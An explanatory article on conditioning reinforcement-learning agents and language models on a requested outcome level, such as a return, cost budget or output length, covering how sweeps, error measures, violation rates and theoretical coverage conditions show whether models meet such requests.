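# Requesting an outcome level from an AI model, and whether the model meets it

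## What it means to condition a model on a requested outcome

Some AI models act on an input that includes the result the user wants. A user can ask a game-playing agent for a score of 200, or a language model for an answer of 500 words. Researchers call this conditioning the model on a requested level, or target, of some outcome. The achieved level, measured from what the model then does or writes, may differ from the target. Anyone who sets such a request or has to approve the result needs to know how much the two tend to differ and why.

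The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback. A bicycle courier's shift can illustrate the terms. The shift is an episode, a run of decisions with a beginning and an end. The courier makes four deliveries, and the points earned for each are the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over the shift, so deliveries worth 4, 5, 0 and 2 points make a return of 11. If the company also counts the red lights the courier rides through, separately from the points, the total for the shift is the safety cost. A courier can easily finish with both a high return and a high safety cost. The policy is the rule, written or habitual, by which the courier picks the next order and the route. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes a policy as a function from the current situation to an action, or to a set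 of probabilities over actions. Bista's definition of the return also includes a discount factor that shrinks later rewards; when the factor is 1, the return is the plain sum used here.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A conditioned agent should instead have many policies and switch between them depending on the return requested. For example, it should ride hard when asked for 15 points and take it easy when asked for 6.

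### Labels written in hindsight

Training such an agent requires only records. Suppose the company has a log of old shifts, good and bad. For every decision in the log, a short program records the situation, the action the courier took, and the points the courier collected from then until the end of the shift. For the shift above, those point totals are 11, 7, 2 and 2. The model then learns to predict the action from the situation and the point total. Nobody asked the courier for 11 points; the program calculated that total after the shift from what happened. When the trained model is used, the user instead enters the total they want.

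Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working algorithm on this idea, following principles that Jürgen Schmidhuber had set out in a companion report. The name refers to a swap. Much of reinforcement learning takes an action as input and predicts the return; here the return goes in and the action comes out. Their commands have two parts, a desired return and a number of steps in which to collect it. With few enough situations, plain counting gives the answer:

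P(action | situation, return, steps) = N(action, situation, return, steps) / N(situation, return, steps)

N is the number of recorded stretches that fit the description. If ten stretches in the courier log began at the depot with two orders left and earned exactly 3 points, and seven of those ten started with the nearer order, then a request for 3 points in that situation produces the nearer order with probability 0.7.

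A toy environment in the same paper shows why the number of steps matters. From the starting state, one action earns 1 point and ends the episode. The other earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only action loses 1 point. The model should take the first action if asked for 1 point in one step, and the other if asked for 1 point in two steps.

Counting breaks down as soon as the log contains no stretch that matches the request, which in any realistic task is nearly always. So a neural network learns an approximation and fills in between the recorded cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used a transformer, the network design behind GPT-style language models, and made the approach popular. Their model reads a sequence of triples, each consisting of a label, a situation and an action, and predicts the next action. The label is the return-to-go:

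R̂(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action, or the equivalent penalty for a wrong guess where the actions are a short list of options. The transformer itself may matter less than the label. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that a small, plain network with the same kind of input matched Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated-locomotion tasks.

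Requesting a high outcome can produce behaviour better than the average in the training records. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with random walks on a small graph, where every step spent away from the goal scores −1. The records contain no expert walks, yet a model trained on them produces shortest paths when asked for the highest possible return, because the few walks that went straight to the goal carry the highest labels. However, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists among the known limits that a request for a very high return may favour actions that succeeded by luck.

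### The loop at use

When the model is in use, the future rewards aren't known yet and can't be added up, so the user has to supply the label, and a few lines of ordinary code keep it up to date. The code gives the model the requested return and the starting situation, and the model picks an action. The environment then produces a reward and a new situation. The code subtracts the reward from the requested return and gives the model the remainder as the new return-to-go. This repeats until the episode ends. Here is a shift with a requested return of 12.

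| Delivery | Return-to-go given to the model | Deliveries left | What happens | Reward | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | Long order across town | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | Heavy parcel, uphill | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Short order, customer not at home | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Short order | 2 | 1 |

The achieved return is 11, and the 1 left over at the end is the shortfall. If the last delivery had earned 5, the remainder would have been −2, an overshoot of two points.

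These are the same rewards as in the logged shift, but the labels differ. In training, the labels for this sequence were 11, 7, 2 and 2. At use, the model received 12, 8, 3 and 3. Training labels are always correct because they are calculated from rewards already logged, but a label at use is set before the model has produced the outcome, and in this run it was wrong from the first delivery on.

The subtraction gives the agent some room to recover. After the failed third delivery, the return-to-go is still 3 with one order left, so a well-trained agent should pick a better-paid order than it would for a return-to-go of 1. The courier agent in the table did not adjust enough. The subtraction can also cause a problem, because subtracting a negative reward raises the return-to-go. Srivastava and colleagues found that in a simulated moon-landing task, where penalties are common, this could push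 the request to values that are not achievable in any situation. During evaluation, they capped it at an estimate of the highest return the environment offers.

### The same idea in language models

Language models can be conditioned on a label similar to the return label. *CTRL* (2019) describes a language model trained on raw text with a control code, a short tag, in front of each passage. The model learns p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c, and the user chooses the code when writing the prompt. If the tag is instead a score that a grader gave the passage, it is a score token, and the user enters the score they want, hoping the text will match it. The main difference from the courier example is that the code stays fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that text models of this kind mostly assume a constant class, while a return-to-go changes with every reward.

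Most people who ask a language model for a level write it into the prompt in ordinary words, without training the model on measured levels. For example, the baseline in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) is an instruction to apply the setting "formality: 2/7". The model can interpret this to some extent, since it has seen the word "formality" and many ratings out of seven. But no training step paired "2/7" with passages whose formality had been measured at 2 out of 7, so nothing established how formal a 2 is or whether the steps between levels are equal. A second language model rated the outputs, and on 29 of 35 dimensions its ratings rose more steeply with a control that acts directly on text generation than with the written number.

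*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) also states, more generally, that language models have "limited inherent understanding of external constraints or specific control targets". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested words instead of numbers and found that Claude Haiku kept coarse differences of intensity but lost finer ones. When the prompt also gave the current setting, that setting influenced the resulting number more than the choice of word did. These results come from one model in one domain, so they may not generalize.

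The same wording can be used whether or not a model was trained to match its output to the request. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) added the sentence "Think for N tokens" to mathematics problems (a token is a word or piece of a word) and trained a model with a reward that depended on the length of its output. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger model the same way, with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. For a model without such training, the same sentence is a plain request.

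Commercial "effort" settings are a harder case because the user chooses a level without specifying an amount of work. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes low, medium and high reasoning effort, which a developer selects with one sentence in the system message, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a training step for variable effort. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the chosen effort value becomes part of the prompt, and Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* calls effort a "behavioral signal" that moves a baseline up or down while Claude still sizes its work to the problem. A user can check whether high effort produces more work than low effort, but can't check whether the model delivered the requested amount, since no amount was requested.

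### Exact targets, upper limits, and what is within reach

"Earn 12 points" and "run at most two red lights" are different sorts of request. The first is an exact target: 11 is a miss and so is 13. The second is an upper limit, and a shift with no red lights at all satisfies it perfectly. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a version of their model for each, and the two reward formulas show the difference precisely. For the exact target, with n the requested and m the produced number of tokens:

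reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α · |n − m|

They set α to 0.0003. With 1,000 tokens requested, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.85, and so does a correct answer of 500. For the upper limit the formula is:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × [α · (n − m) + 0.5, held between 0 and 1]

With the same α, the 1,500-token answer now gets a reward of 0.35 and the 500-token answer gets 0.65, so finishing under budget raises the reward and only going over lowers it. The limit is deliberately soft, so that a correct answer slightly over budget still scores higher than a wrong one. A correct answer's reward reaches zero only when it is about 1,667 tokens over.

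Hindsight labels support only requests for an exact outcome. A recorded shift with two red lights carries the label 2, so a request for 2 asks for behaviour like that of shifts with two red lights, whereas a company that sets a limit of 2 means at most two. In much published work, researchers instead enter a very large return to ask for as much as possible. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, describe this as the standard way to evaluate such models. A good score under that protocol is weak evidence that a request for a middling return would produce one.

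Whether a model is likely to meet a request depends on the request's feasibility and coverage. A request is feasible if the agent could reach it from its current situation. If the best order pays 5 points, a shift of four deliveries can earn at most 20, so a request for 25 is infeasible. Feasibility can also change during an episode. A request for 12 is feasible at the start of the shift, but if the courier still needs 8 points with one delivery left, it is no longer feasible. Coverage is the amount of training data near the requested level in the situation at hand. A return of 20 may be feasible for the courier, but if no logged shift earned more than 15, the model has no examples of reaching 20 to learn from. Rawat notes that for returns far above anything in the data, the model's behaviour "is not constrained by the training objective".

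Training data can cover modest requests poorly, as well as ambitious ones. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes in the training pool to steer learning towards high scores. They warn that the finished agent may not reliably follow requests for low returns, because low-return episodes were in the pool only early in training.

### What the training objective leaves unchecked

Even when a requested return is feasible and well covered by the training data, the model is not guaranteed to achieve it. The loss in Chen and colleagues' method compares a predicted action with a recorded one. It does not include the return the model would achieve if it acted, and could not, because training uses a fixed log and collects no new episodes. Upside-down reinforcement learning does collect new episodes, but it relabels each one with the return it achieved. If an agent is asked for 12 and earns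 7, the episode becomes a valid training example for 7, and the method never counts the miss as an error.

Worse, a model can predict recorded actions well while making almost no use of the label. If the couriers in the log nearly always did the same thing in the same place, the place alone predicts the action, and the return adds almost no information. Srivastava and colleagues had a problem of this kind with networks that simply received the command alongside the situation. The results were very inconsistent, and reliability improved only with designs that make the command hard to ignore. They concluded that the training objective alone is not enough.

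Aggarwal and Welleck trained their models with a reward that includes the gap between requested and produced length. Most return-conditioned agents have no comparable term in their training objective. Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated, but five years later Yang and Zhang found large gaps and called the match between the two "fundamental yet often overlooked". A low training loss does not show whether an agent delivers the outcome a user requests. To find out, evaluators have to request a range of levels, let the model act, and measure the results.

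## How to measure whether a model meets the request

A sweep is a test that runs a model at a range of requested levels. Its result depends a good deal on which levels and formula the evaluators choose.

### Running a sweep

The first step is to choose the range of requests. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested agents on simulated walking robots and Atari games. They excluded the lowest and highest 5% of returns in the training data and spaced seven targets evenly over the remaining range. Even spacing gives rare returns the same weight as common ones, whereas targets drawn in proportion to the data would mostly test the agent on the returns it has seen most often.

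The next step is to run many episodes at each target. Tanaka and colleagues trained three copies of each agent from different random starting points and ran every copy for 100 episodes per target with the robots and 10 with the games. Several copies are necessary because two agents trained the same way can respond differently to the same request. Methods being compared should all get the same requests. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) drew a random target return and a random cost budget for each test, then reused those draws for every method. For a limit written into a prompt, a useful control is the same prompt with an irrelevant sentence in place of the limit.

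The evaluator then plots the achieved level against the requested level. If the model does exactly what the user asks, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above it are overshoots and points below it are undershoots. A horizontal line of points means the request makes no difference. Plotting single runs as well as averages is useful, because an average can lie on the diagonal even when no single run does.

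### Measures for an exact target

Suppose an evaluator tests the courier agent with five requests and 20 shifts for each. The numbers are invented.

| Requested return | Mean achieved return | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | +6.0 |
| 6 | 9.5 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 10.5 | +1.5 |
| 12 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 11.0 | −4.0 |

The agent reacts to the request a little, but it earns roughly 10 points whatever the user asks for.

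The simplest summary is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap over n requests:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |achieved − requested|

The average error here is (6 + 3.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 4) / 5 = 3.4 points. Interpreting that number requires a baseline, such as an agent that ignores the request and always earns 9 points. Its error would be 3.6, so the agent tested here is barely better than one with no return input. The same comparison can be made for published results. Tanaka and colleagues rescale returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On that scale, an agent that always scored 50 would have an error of about 28.6 over seven evenly spaced targets. The original Decision Transformer had an error of 37.3 on one dataset for a four-legged robot, so always scoring 50 would have been closer to the targets on average.

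The mean absolute error also hides the direction of the misses. Averaging the signed gaps instead gives +1.0, which looks small only because overshoots and undershoots cancel. (For a written attribute such as formality, evaluators can also separate miscalibration from side effects on other attributes.)

Yang and Zhang use the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (achieved − requested)² ]

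The root mean squared error for the courier agent is about 3.8. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the 6-point miss makes up about a third of the total absolute error but half of the total squared error. The root mean squared error is never smaller than the mean absolute error, and neither measure shows whether the results were above or below the requested level.

With either formula, the error can depend on whether the evaluator averages the runs before or after taking the gap between the requested and achieved scores. Suppose an agent asked for 12 points earns 6 in half its runs and 18 in the other half. Its average is 12, but every run is 6 points off. Tanaka and colleagues define their error on a single run, so this agent would get an error of 6. Yang and Zhang's formula uses one achieved score per target, based on 30 runs, which implies that they average first. The same agent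 would then get an error of 0.

The slope of the best-fitting straight line measures how strongly the model responds:

slope = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)²

where x is the requested level, y is the achieved level, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A perfect model has a slope of 1. The courier agent's slope is 13.5 / 90 = 0.15, so asking for 10 more points yields only 1.5 more. However, a slope of 1 doesn't rule out a constant offset. An agent that always earns 3 points too many has a slope of 1 and a mean absolute error of 3.0, nearly as bad as the 3.4 above, but it is far more useful. A user who wants 12 points from it can ask for 9. To get 12 from the courier agent, the user would have to follow its line out to a request of about 22, which is more than the 20 points a shift can pay.

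Rank correlation measures only whether higher requests lead to higher results. With d as the difference between a request's rank and its result's rank, and no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

In the table, only the results for 9 and 12 are in the wrong order, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. But ρ would still be 0.9 if all five results lay between 10.0 and 10.1 in the same order. Ordinary correlation is also 0.9 for this table, so it does not help much either. The high correlation that Chen and colleagues reported is therefore evidence that their agent responded to requests, but it does not show how close the results came to the requested levels.

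### Why one high target is not enough

The usual benchmark test makes a single very high request and counts only the score, not how far it is from the request. A courier agent that earns 14 points whatever the request therefore beats one that matches every request up to 13 exactly. In the five-request sweep, the first agent has a mean absolute error of 5.4, while the second has an error of at most 0.4, provided it earns at least 13 points when asked for 15.

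In Yang and Zhang's results, a method that scored higher than another followed its targets less closely. They compared Decision Transformer with QT, which adds a preference for actions with high estimated returns to the usual imitation loss. Summed over nine robot datasets, QT scored 808.6 at high targets and Decision Transformer 685.4. But in the sweep, QT's average root mean squared error was 34.2, against 21.4 for Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang attribute the larger error to the added preference, which pushes the agent towards high-value actions even when the user asks for little. Their own method came first on both measures, so scoring high and following the target don't have to conflict.

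Testing only one mid-range target can also mislead, because even a nearly flat line crosses the diagonal somewhere. The courier agent's line crosses it at about 10.2, so the agent would look excellent if tested only at 10 points. Tanaka and colleagues found this pattern in StARformer, a variant of Decision Transformer. On one dataset, its errors were low at targets of 50 and 66.7, but its average error over all seven targets was 32.8.

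### Requests inside and outside the training data

The range of the sweep can change the result even if the agent stays the same. If the evaluator had requested only 9 and 12 points, the courier agent's mean absolute error would have been 1.75. If the evaluator had instead added a sixth request, for 20 points, and the agent had again earned 11, the error would have risen to 4.3. No logged shift earned more than 15 points. Published evaluations also use different ranges. Yang and Zhang swept from the lowest to the highest return on the benchmark's scale, whereas Tanaka and colleagues trimmed both ends of the data.

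A sweep of targets within the range of the training data tests whether the agent learned to use the request, and a wider sweep also tests whether it can extrapolate. Evaluators should report the two results separately, because an average over both depends mostly on how many extreme targets they included. The range users will request is the one that matters to someone approving an agent for use.

### Limits: the average or every run

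With C as the safety cost of a run and B as the upper limit, three measures are common:

violation rate = share of runs with C > B

excess cost = average of max(0, C − B)

cost ratio = average C / B

Suppose a company sets a limit of two red lights per shift and watches two agents for ten shifts each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights per shift | none in six shifts, 4 in the other four | 2 in every shift |
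| Mean cost | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Cost ratio | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Violation rate | 40% | 0% |
| Excess cost | 0.8 | 0 |

Agent A runs fewer red lights on average than Agent B, but it breaks the limit in four shifts out of ten, while Agent B never does. The average is the right measure if the company pays a small fine for each red light, but if four red lights in one shift can get a courier fired, the company needs the violation rate.

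Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly judges methods by their average cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) describes the standard constraint as a budget for the expected cost over all episodes. Its method updates a budget at every step but still aims to satisfy a constraint on expected cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as safe if its average cost ratio is at most 1, and acknowledges that this criterion constrains only the average.

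That average can combine results from several trained agents as well as from several episodes. On a driving task called CarGoal2, Keswani and colleagues report a cost ratio of 0.65 for their method, which counts as safe, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that wide means one of the three agents must have averaged about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, while the other two were close to zero.

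Averaging over different limits hides even more. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a widely used benchmark that tests each method at three limits and averages the cost ratios. (Its formula adds a small constant to the cost and to the limit to avoid division by zero.) An agent that always incurs a cost of 16, whatever the limit, has ratios of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.93, so the agent passes. Similarly, plain imitation of all the recorded behaviour, which takes no limit as input, averaged below 1 on six of the 23 tasks in the benchmark's main results. Reporting a separate ratio for each limit would reveal an agent like this.

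Kwon and colleagues argue for reporting the violation rate and the excess cost as well as the mean cost. They compared an agent called Safe AD with A-Lag, a version that steers away from actions with high predicted cost. On a simulated running robot with a hidden speed limit, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost than Safe AD (3.59 against 3.70) but went over budget in more episodes (15.8% against 12.3%). The budgets in these tests varied from 0 to 15, so an agent with a low mean cost could still exceed the small ones.

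The violation rate has a blind spot of its own, since it counts a narrow miss and a disaster alike. Kwon and colleagues write the connection as:

excess cost = violation rate × average overrun in the violating runs

On a four-legged robot, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. Both had an excess cost of about 2.2, because when they went over budget, A-Lag did so by about 12 on average and Safe AD by about 6.

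Estimating a violation rate also takes more runs than people tend to expect. An agent that breaks its limit in 14% of runs still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 20 runs without a violation. Ruling out a 5% violation rate with about 95% confidence takes about 60 runs, all without a violation.

### Whether falling short counts as an error

An evaluator who uses mean absolute error for an upper limit penalises the agent for staying below the limit. If the limit is two red lights, a shift in which the agent runs none counts as an error of 2. But if the evaluator ignores undershoot, an agent can meet almost any limit by achieving very little. Kwon and colleagues tested agents in a grid world where they had to find a hidden goal. CDT had the lowest violation rate of the three methods compared, 10.8%, but it almost never found the goal. An evaluator who reports a violation rate therefore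 also needs to report how well the agent did the task.

Measures for text length make the choice explicit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, adapted a benchmark in which the prompt asks for a length equal to, at most or at least a target. They use two formulas. The first is the length deviation:

LD = (produced length − requested length) / requested length

For exact targets they report the average of its absolute value. Dividing by the target means that 16 tokens too many count as 50% on a request for 32 tokens and under 2% on a request for 1,024. The second formula is the length score, which runs from 0 to 100:

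- Too short (LD below 0), for "equal to" and "at least": LS = 100 · e^(5 · LD)
- Too long (LD above 0), for "equal to" and "at most": LS = 100 · e^(−2 · LD)
- In all other cases: LS = 100

On a request for an exact length, an answer 20% too short scores 37, and one 20% too long scores 67. The score therefore penalizes an answer more for being too short than for being too long, and someone paying by the token may well disagree with that weighting. On an "at most" request, the short answer scores 100, but a one-word answer would too.

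The two measures can rank models differently. On exact requests, GPT-4o had an average deviation of 74% and a score of 35.5. The newer GPT-5.4 had a much larger average deviation, 135%, but a slightly better score, 37.4. A few extremely long answers can dominate the average deviation, because an answer ten times the requested length deviates by 900%, while an answer that is too short can deviate by at most 100%. They affect the score less because each answer can lose at most 100 points.

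## How to judge beforehand which targets an agent can reach

A sweep shows which targets an agent reaches, but it requires training the agent and running it many times. The training log can rule out many targets earlier. A return-conditioned agent copies the recorded behaviour with probabilities adjusted by a short formula.

### Recorded habits, reweighted

In the courier log, ten stretches matched a request for 3 points. Seven of them started with the nearer order, so counting gave that order a probability of 0.7. Suppose these ten came from 100 stretches that began at the depot with two orders left, and that couriers started 40 with the nearer order and 60 with the farther one. Then 7 of the 40 earned exactly 3 points, and so did 3 of the 60.

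Bayes' rule also gives 0.7. For a situation s, an action a and a return g, there are two ways to work out the share of stretches that both begin with a and earn g:

P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) · P(a | s, g)

Dividing both sides by P(g | s) gives the conditioned policy:

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

For the nearer order, that is 0.4 × 0.175 / 0.1 = 0.7. The first factor, 0.4, is how often the action was taken in the recorded data. The fraction raises or lowers it according to how often the action led to the requested return. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that training approaches this policy when data are unlimited and the network can represent any policy.

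The formula can fail in several ways. If no recorded stretch from this situation earned the requested return, P(g | s) is zero and the formula is undefined. A neural network still outputs an action, but that action depends on how the network happens to generalize beyond the log. If only one stretch earned the requested 9 points, the formula gives probability 1 to whatever that courier did first, however odd. An action that no courier took in this situation has a recorded probability of zero, and no request can raise it. If both orders lead to the requested 3 points equally often, the fraction is 1 and the agent imitates the log, as if the user had requested nothing.

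*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several outcomes at once, so a request can pair a return with a safety cost. The log then has to contain that combination. It may have many shifts with 15 points and many with no red lights, but none with both.

### Lucky episodes

The formula registers how often an action led to a return, but not whether the action or chance was responsible. Suppose action A pays 10 or −10 with equal chance, action B always pays 4, and the log contains both equally often. A quarter of the recorded episodes earned 10, and all of them used A:

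P(A | 10) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1

The highest request, 10, and the lowest, −10, therefore both produce A, which earns 0 on average. A request for 4 always produces B, which earns 4 every time, so the user gets more on average by asking for 4 than for 10. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. Rawat describes this as a general pattern in which, when chance affects outcomes, requesting a high return favours actions with a chance of a very high return over actions with a high average return.

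In this example, the user can avoid the problem by asking for 4. Sometimes no request works. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every episode returns either 0 or 1. With numbers filled in, a good action pays 1 in 99% of cases but makes up only 1% of the log, and a bad action pays 1 in 1% of cases and makes up the rest. A request for 1 gives the good action this probability:

0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5

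The bad action is so common in the log that it has as many lucky wins as the good action has ordinary ones. The agent earns 0.5 on average when it could earn 0.99, and the only other return to request is 0.

### A guarantee with three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that an agent following the formula comes close to its target under three conditions:

- Coverage: from every possible start, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earned exactly the requested return.
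- Near-determinism: in every situation, each action has one normal result, and anything else happens with probability ε at most. (The starting situation may vary at random.)
- Consistency: the return-to-go falls by exactly the reward collected at each step.

If episodes last H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the average achieved return falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

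Without randomness, ε and the shortfall are both 0, so every run reaches the target. The agent picks only actions that some recorded episode took on its way to the same remainder, and those actions lead to the same place again.

Even a little chance weakens the bound considerably. For a shift of four deliveries with ε at 1% and α at 10%, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.92 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 9.6 of the courier's 20 possible points. If α is 1%, meaning that only 1% of recorded shifts earned the requested return, the bound rises to 16.3, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return of 4. The bound is weaker for rare returns because a larger share of the episodes that earned them may have done so by luck. Long episodes leave even less room for chance. With 1,000 steps and α at 10%, ε has to be below 1 in 12,000 before the bound rules anything out.

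Language models have an advantage here. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* points out that in text generation, the next situation is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so the effect of an action is not random.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. For a finite log, Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive another error term, which also grows as coverage shrinks, but here coverage matters in every situation where the agent makes a request. Halving the data-dependent part of this term takes 16 times as much data, though they don't know whether the bound could be tighter. For agents that keep retraining on their own episodes, Štrupl (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, estimates how policies and their results depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

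All three conditions matter. Near-determinism fails in the problem with actions A and B, because A has no normal result, and a request for 10 falls short by 10 points on average. Even slight randomness can cause a large shortfall if few episodes earned the requested return. In the example with returns of 0 and 1, ε is 1%, but only 2% of the recorded episodes earned 1. The theorem therefore allows a shortfall of about 0.53, and the actual shortfall is 0.5.

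Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, an agent can fail because too few recorded episodes scored highly. In another of their examples, the first action leads to one of two places. In the better place, the productive action earns 1 point per step, but only one in ten recorded actions is productive. In the worse place, it earns 0.5 points, and half the recorded actions are productive. Each additional point makes a recorded episode ten times rarer in the better place and four times rarer in the worse one, so a request for 3 points mostly sends the agent to the worse place. Only a request for more than half a point per step, which is more than the worse place allows, would send it to the better one. With 20 steps, fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion earned that much.

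The same thing happened with networks trained on a log of random walks in a simulated task where a point moves across a plane towards a goal region. In one version, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, and walks that reached the goal usually lost more reward in the ring than they gained at the goal. The log therefore contained almost no positive returns, and none of the return-conditioned agents learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the same methods performed well.

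The consistency condition concerns the code that updates the request. Suppose a shift has two deliveries, the courier can choose an order worth 0 or 2 points each time, and the log contains all four combinations equally often. A user requests 2. If the code correctly subtracts the points from the first delivery from the return-to-go, the courier earns 2 every shift. If the code instead resets the return-to-go to 0 after the first delivery, the courier earns 0 or 2, for an average of 1. If it forgets to subtract, the courier earns 2 or 4, for an average of 3. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately broke this condition when they capped the return-to-go in the moon-landing task.

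### Why the agent cannot join good parts of different episodes

Coverage refers to whole returns, from the current situation to the end of the episode. A target can therefore be feasible, with every step towards it somewhere in the log, and still have no coverage. The following example adapts one from the appendix by Brandfonbrener and colleagues to couriers. In some recorded shifts, couriers start at the depot, and half of them ride to the market, where they always take an order worth 0 points. In other shifts, couriers start at the station, pass through the same market, and take an order worth 1 point.

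A courier at the depot could ride to the market and take the better order. But every recorded shift from the depot earned 0, so the formula is undefined for a request of 1. If the request is 0, the agent goes to the market half the time, where the return-to-go is still 0, so it picks the worthless order. Traditional reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it estimates the value of being at the market from all the shifts that passed through it.

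A user could raise the request from 0 to 1 once the agent reaches the market. This breaks consistency, but it would earn the point in half the shifts. The change fails with a model like Decision Transformer, which also takes the history as input, because no recorded courier who came from the depot took the better order.

Neural networks might still fill such gaps by generalizing, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in the plane with a wall added. Some recorded episodes ran upwards from the start, and others ran from the left side to the goal. A small network that received only the current situation as input did almost as well as the traditional methods. By copying the usual behaviour, it happened to reach places from which the log contained routes to the goal. When the researchers added distracting episodes that ran from the start to the right, the network failed. Decision Transformer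 had failed even without them.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, give an example with three recorded episodes that returned 80, 81 and 75. A consistent request has to be one of these three numbers, so the agent can earn at most 81, although a mix of actions from different episodes would earn more. Their method drops consistency and, at each step, requests the highest return-to-go on record for the current situation. If no chance is involved, this number can simply be looked up; otherwise a second model estimates it. The method aims for the highest possible return, so it does not help a user who wants exactly 60. The lookup is still useful to that user because it shows the highest return on record from a given situation. However, the record includes lucky results, so in the problem with actions A and B the lookup gives 10.

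### Requesting an average instead of a single result

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested the luck problem on trained agents. Their gambling task has three actions. The first gives a reward of either 5 or −15, and the second gives either 1 or −6, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The third always gives 1. The log contains each action equally often, and Bayes' rule predicts the following results.

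| Requested return | Action | Average achieved return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | First | −5 |
| 1 | Third in two-thirds of runs, second in one-third | −0.17 |
| −6 | Second | −2.5 |
| −15 | First | −5 |

No request reliably leads the agent to choose the third action, the only one with a positive average return. With the best request Paster and colleagues found, a trained Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. They explain that selecting the episodes that earned 1 leaves out the second action's losses, so the agent learns as if that action always wins.

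They turned this observation into an exact condition. An agent can achieve an outcome in every run if, and only if, selecting the recorded episodes with that outcome doesn't change how the environment appears to behave. That is, each next situation must be as likely in the selected episodes as in the full log, given everything that has happened so far. Their earlier draft considered only the latest situation and action. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and co-authors, 2022) presents a counterexample, so the corrected condition covers the whole history. That paper's method also separates what actions control from what chance decides, and it did significantly better than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

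Where chance affects rewards, returns usually fail this condition. Paster and colleagues therefore replace the return label in a method called ESPER, which has three phases:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. The training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help to predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
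3. An ordinary conditioned agent trains with these averages as labels.

In the problem with actions A and B, the A episodes would form one cluster labeled 0 and the B episodes another labeled 4. The label 10 no longer appears, so a user can tell before any test that nothing in the log averages 10. Requesting 0 now makes sense, but only as an average, because each run of A still earns 10 or −10.

In the gambling task, ESPER earned 1.0, the best possible result, with the right request, and other requests produced averages as low as −5. Paster and colleagues also used the board game Connect Four, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the log came from a strong player and half from a player who stacked pieces in that column and hoped for the mistake. Both kinds of play produced wins, so a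 return-conditioned agent asked to win sometimes gambled on the mistake too. It is unclear how much this lowered its average, which is 0.2 or less in the paper's text but 0.8 for a transformer and 0.24 for a smaller network in its tables. ESPER averaged 0.99, and it lost just as reliably when asked to lose.

The third task was a version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048 that the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The log mixed random and expert play. The return-conditioned agent won at most 57% of its games, and increasing the data from 5% of the log to all 5 million steps made no difference. ESPER's win rate followed the requested rate from about 30% to 80%. An ordinary return label can't specify a win rate, because each game in the log is either a win or a loss.

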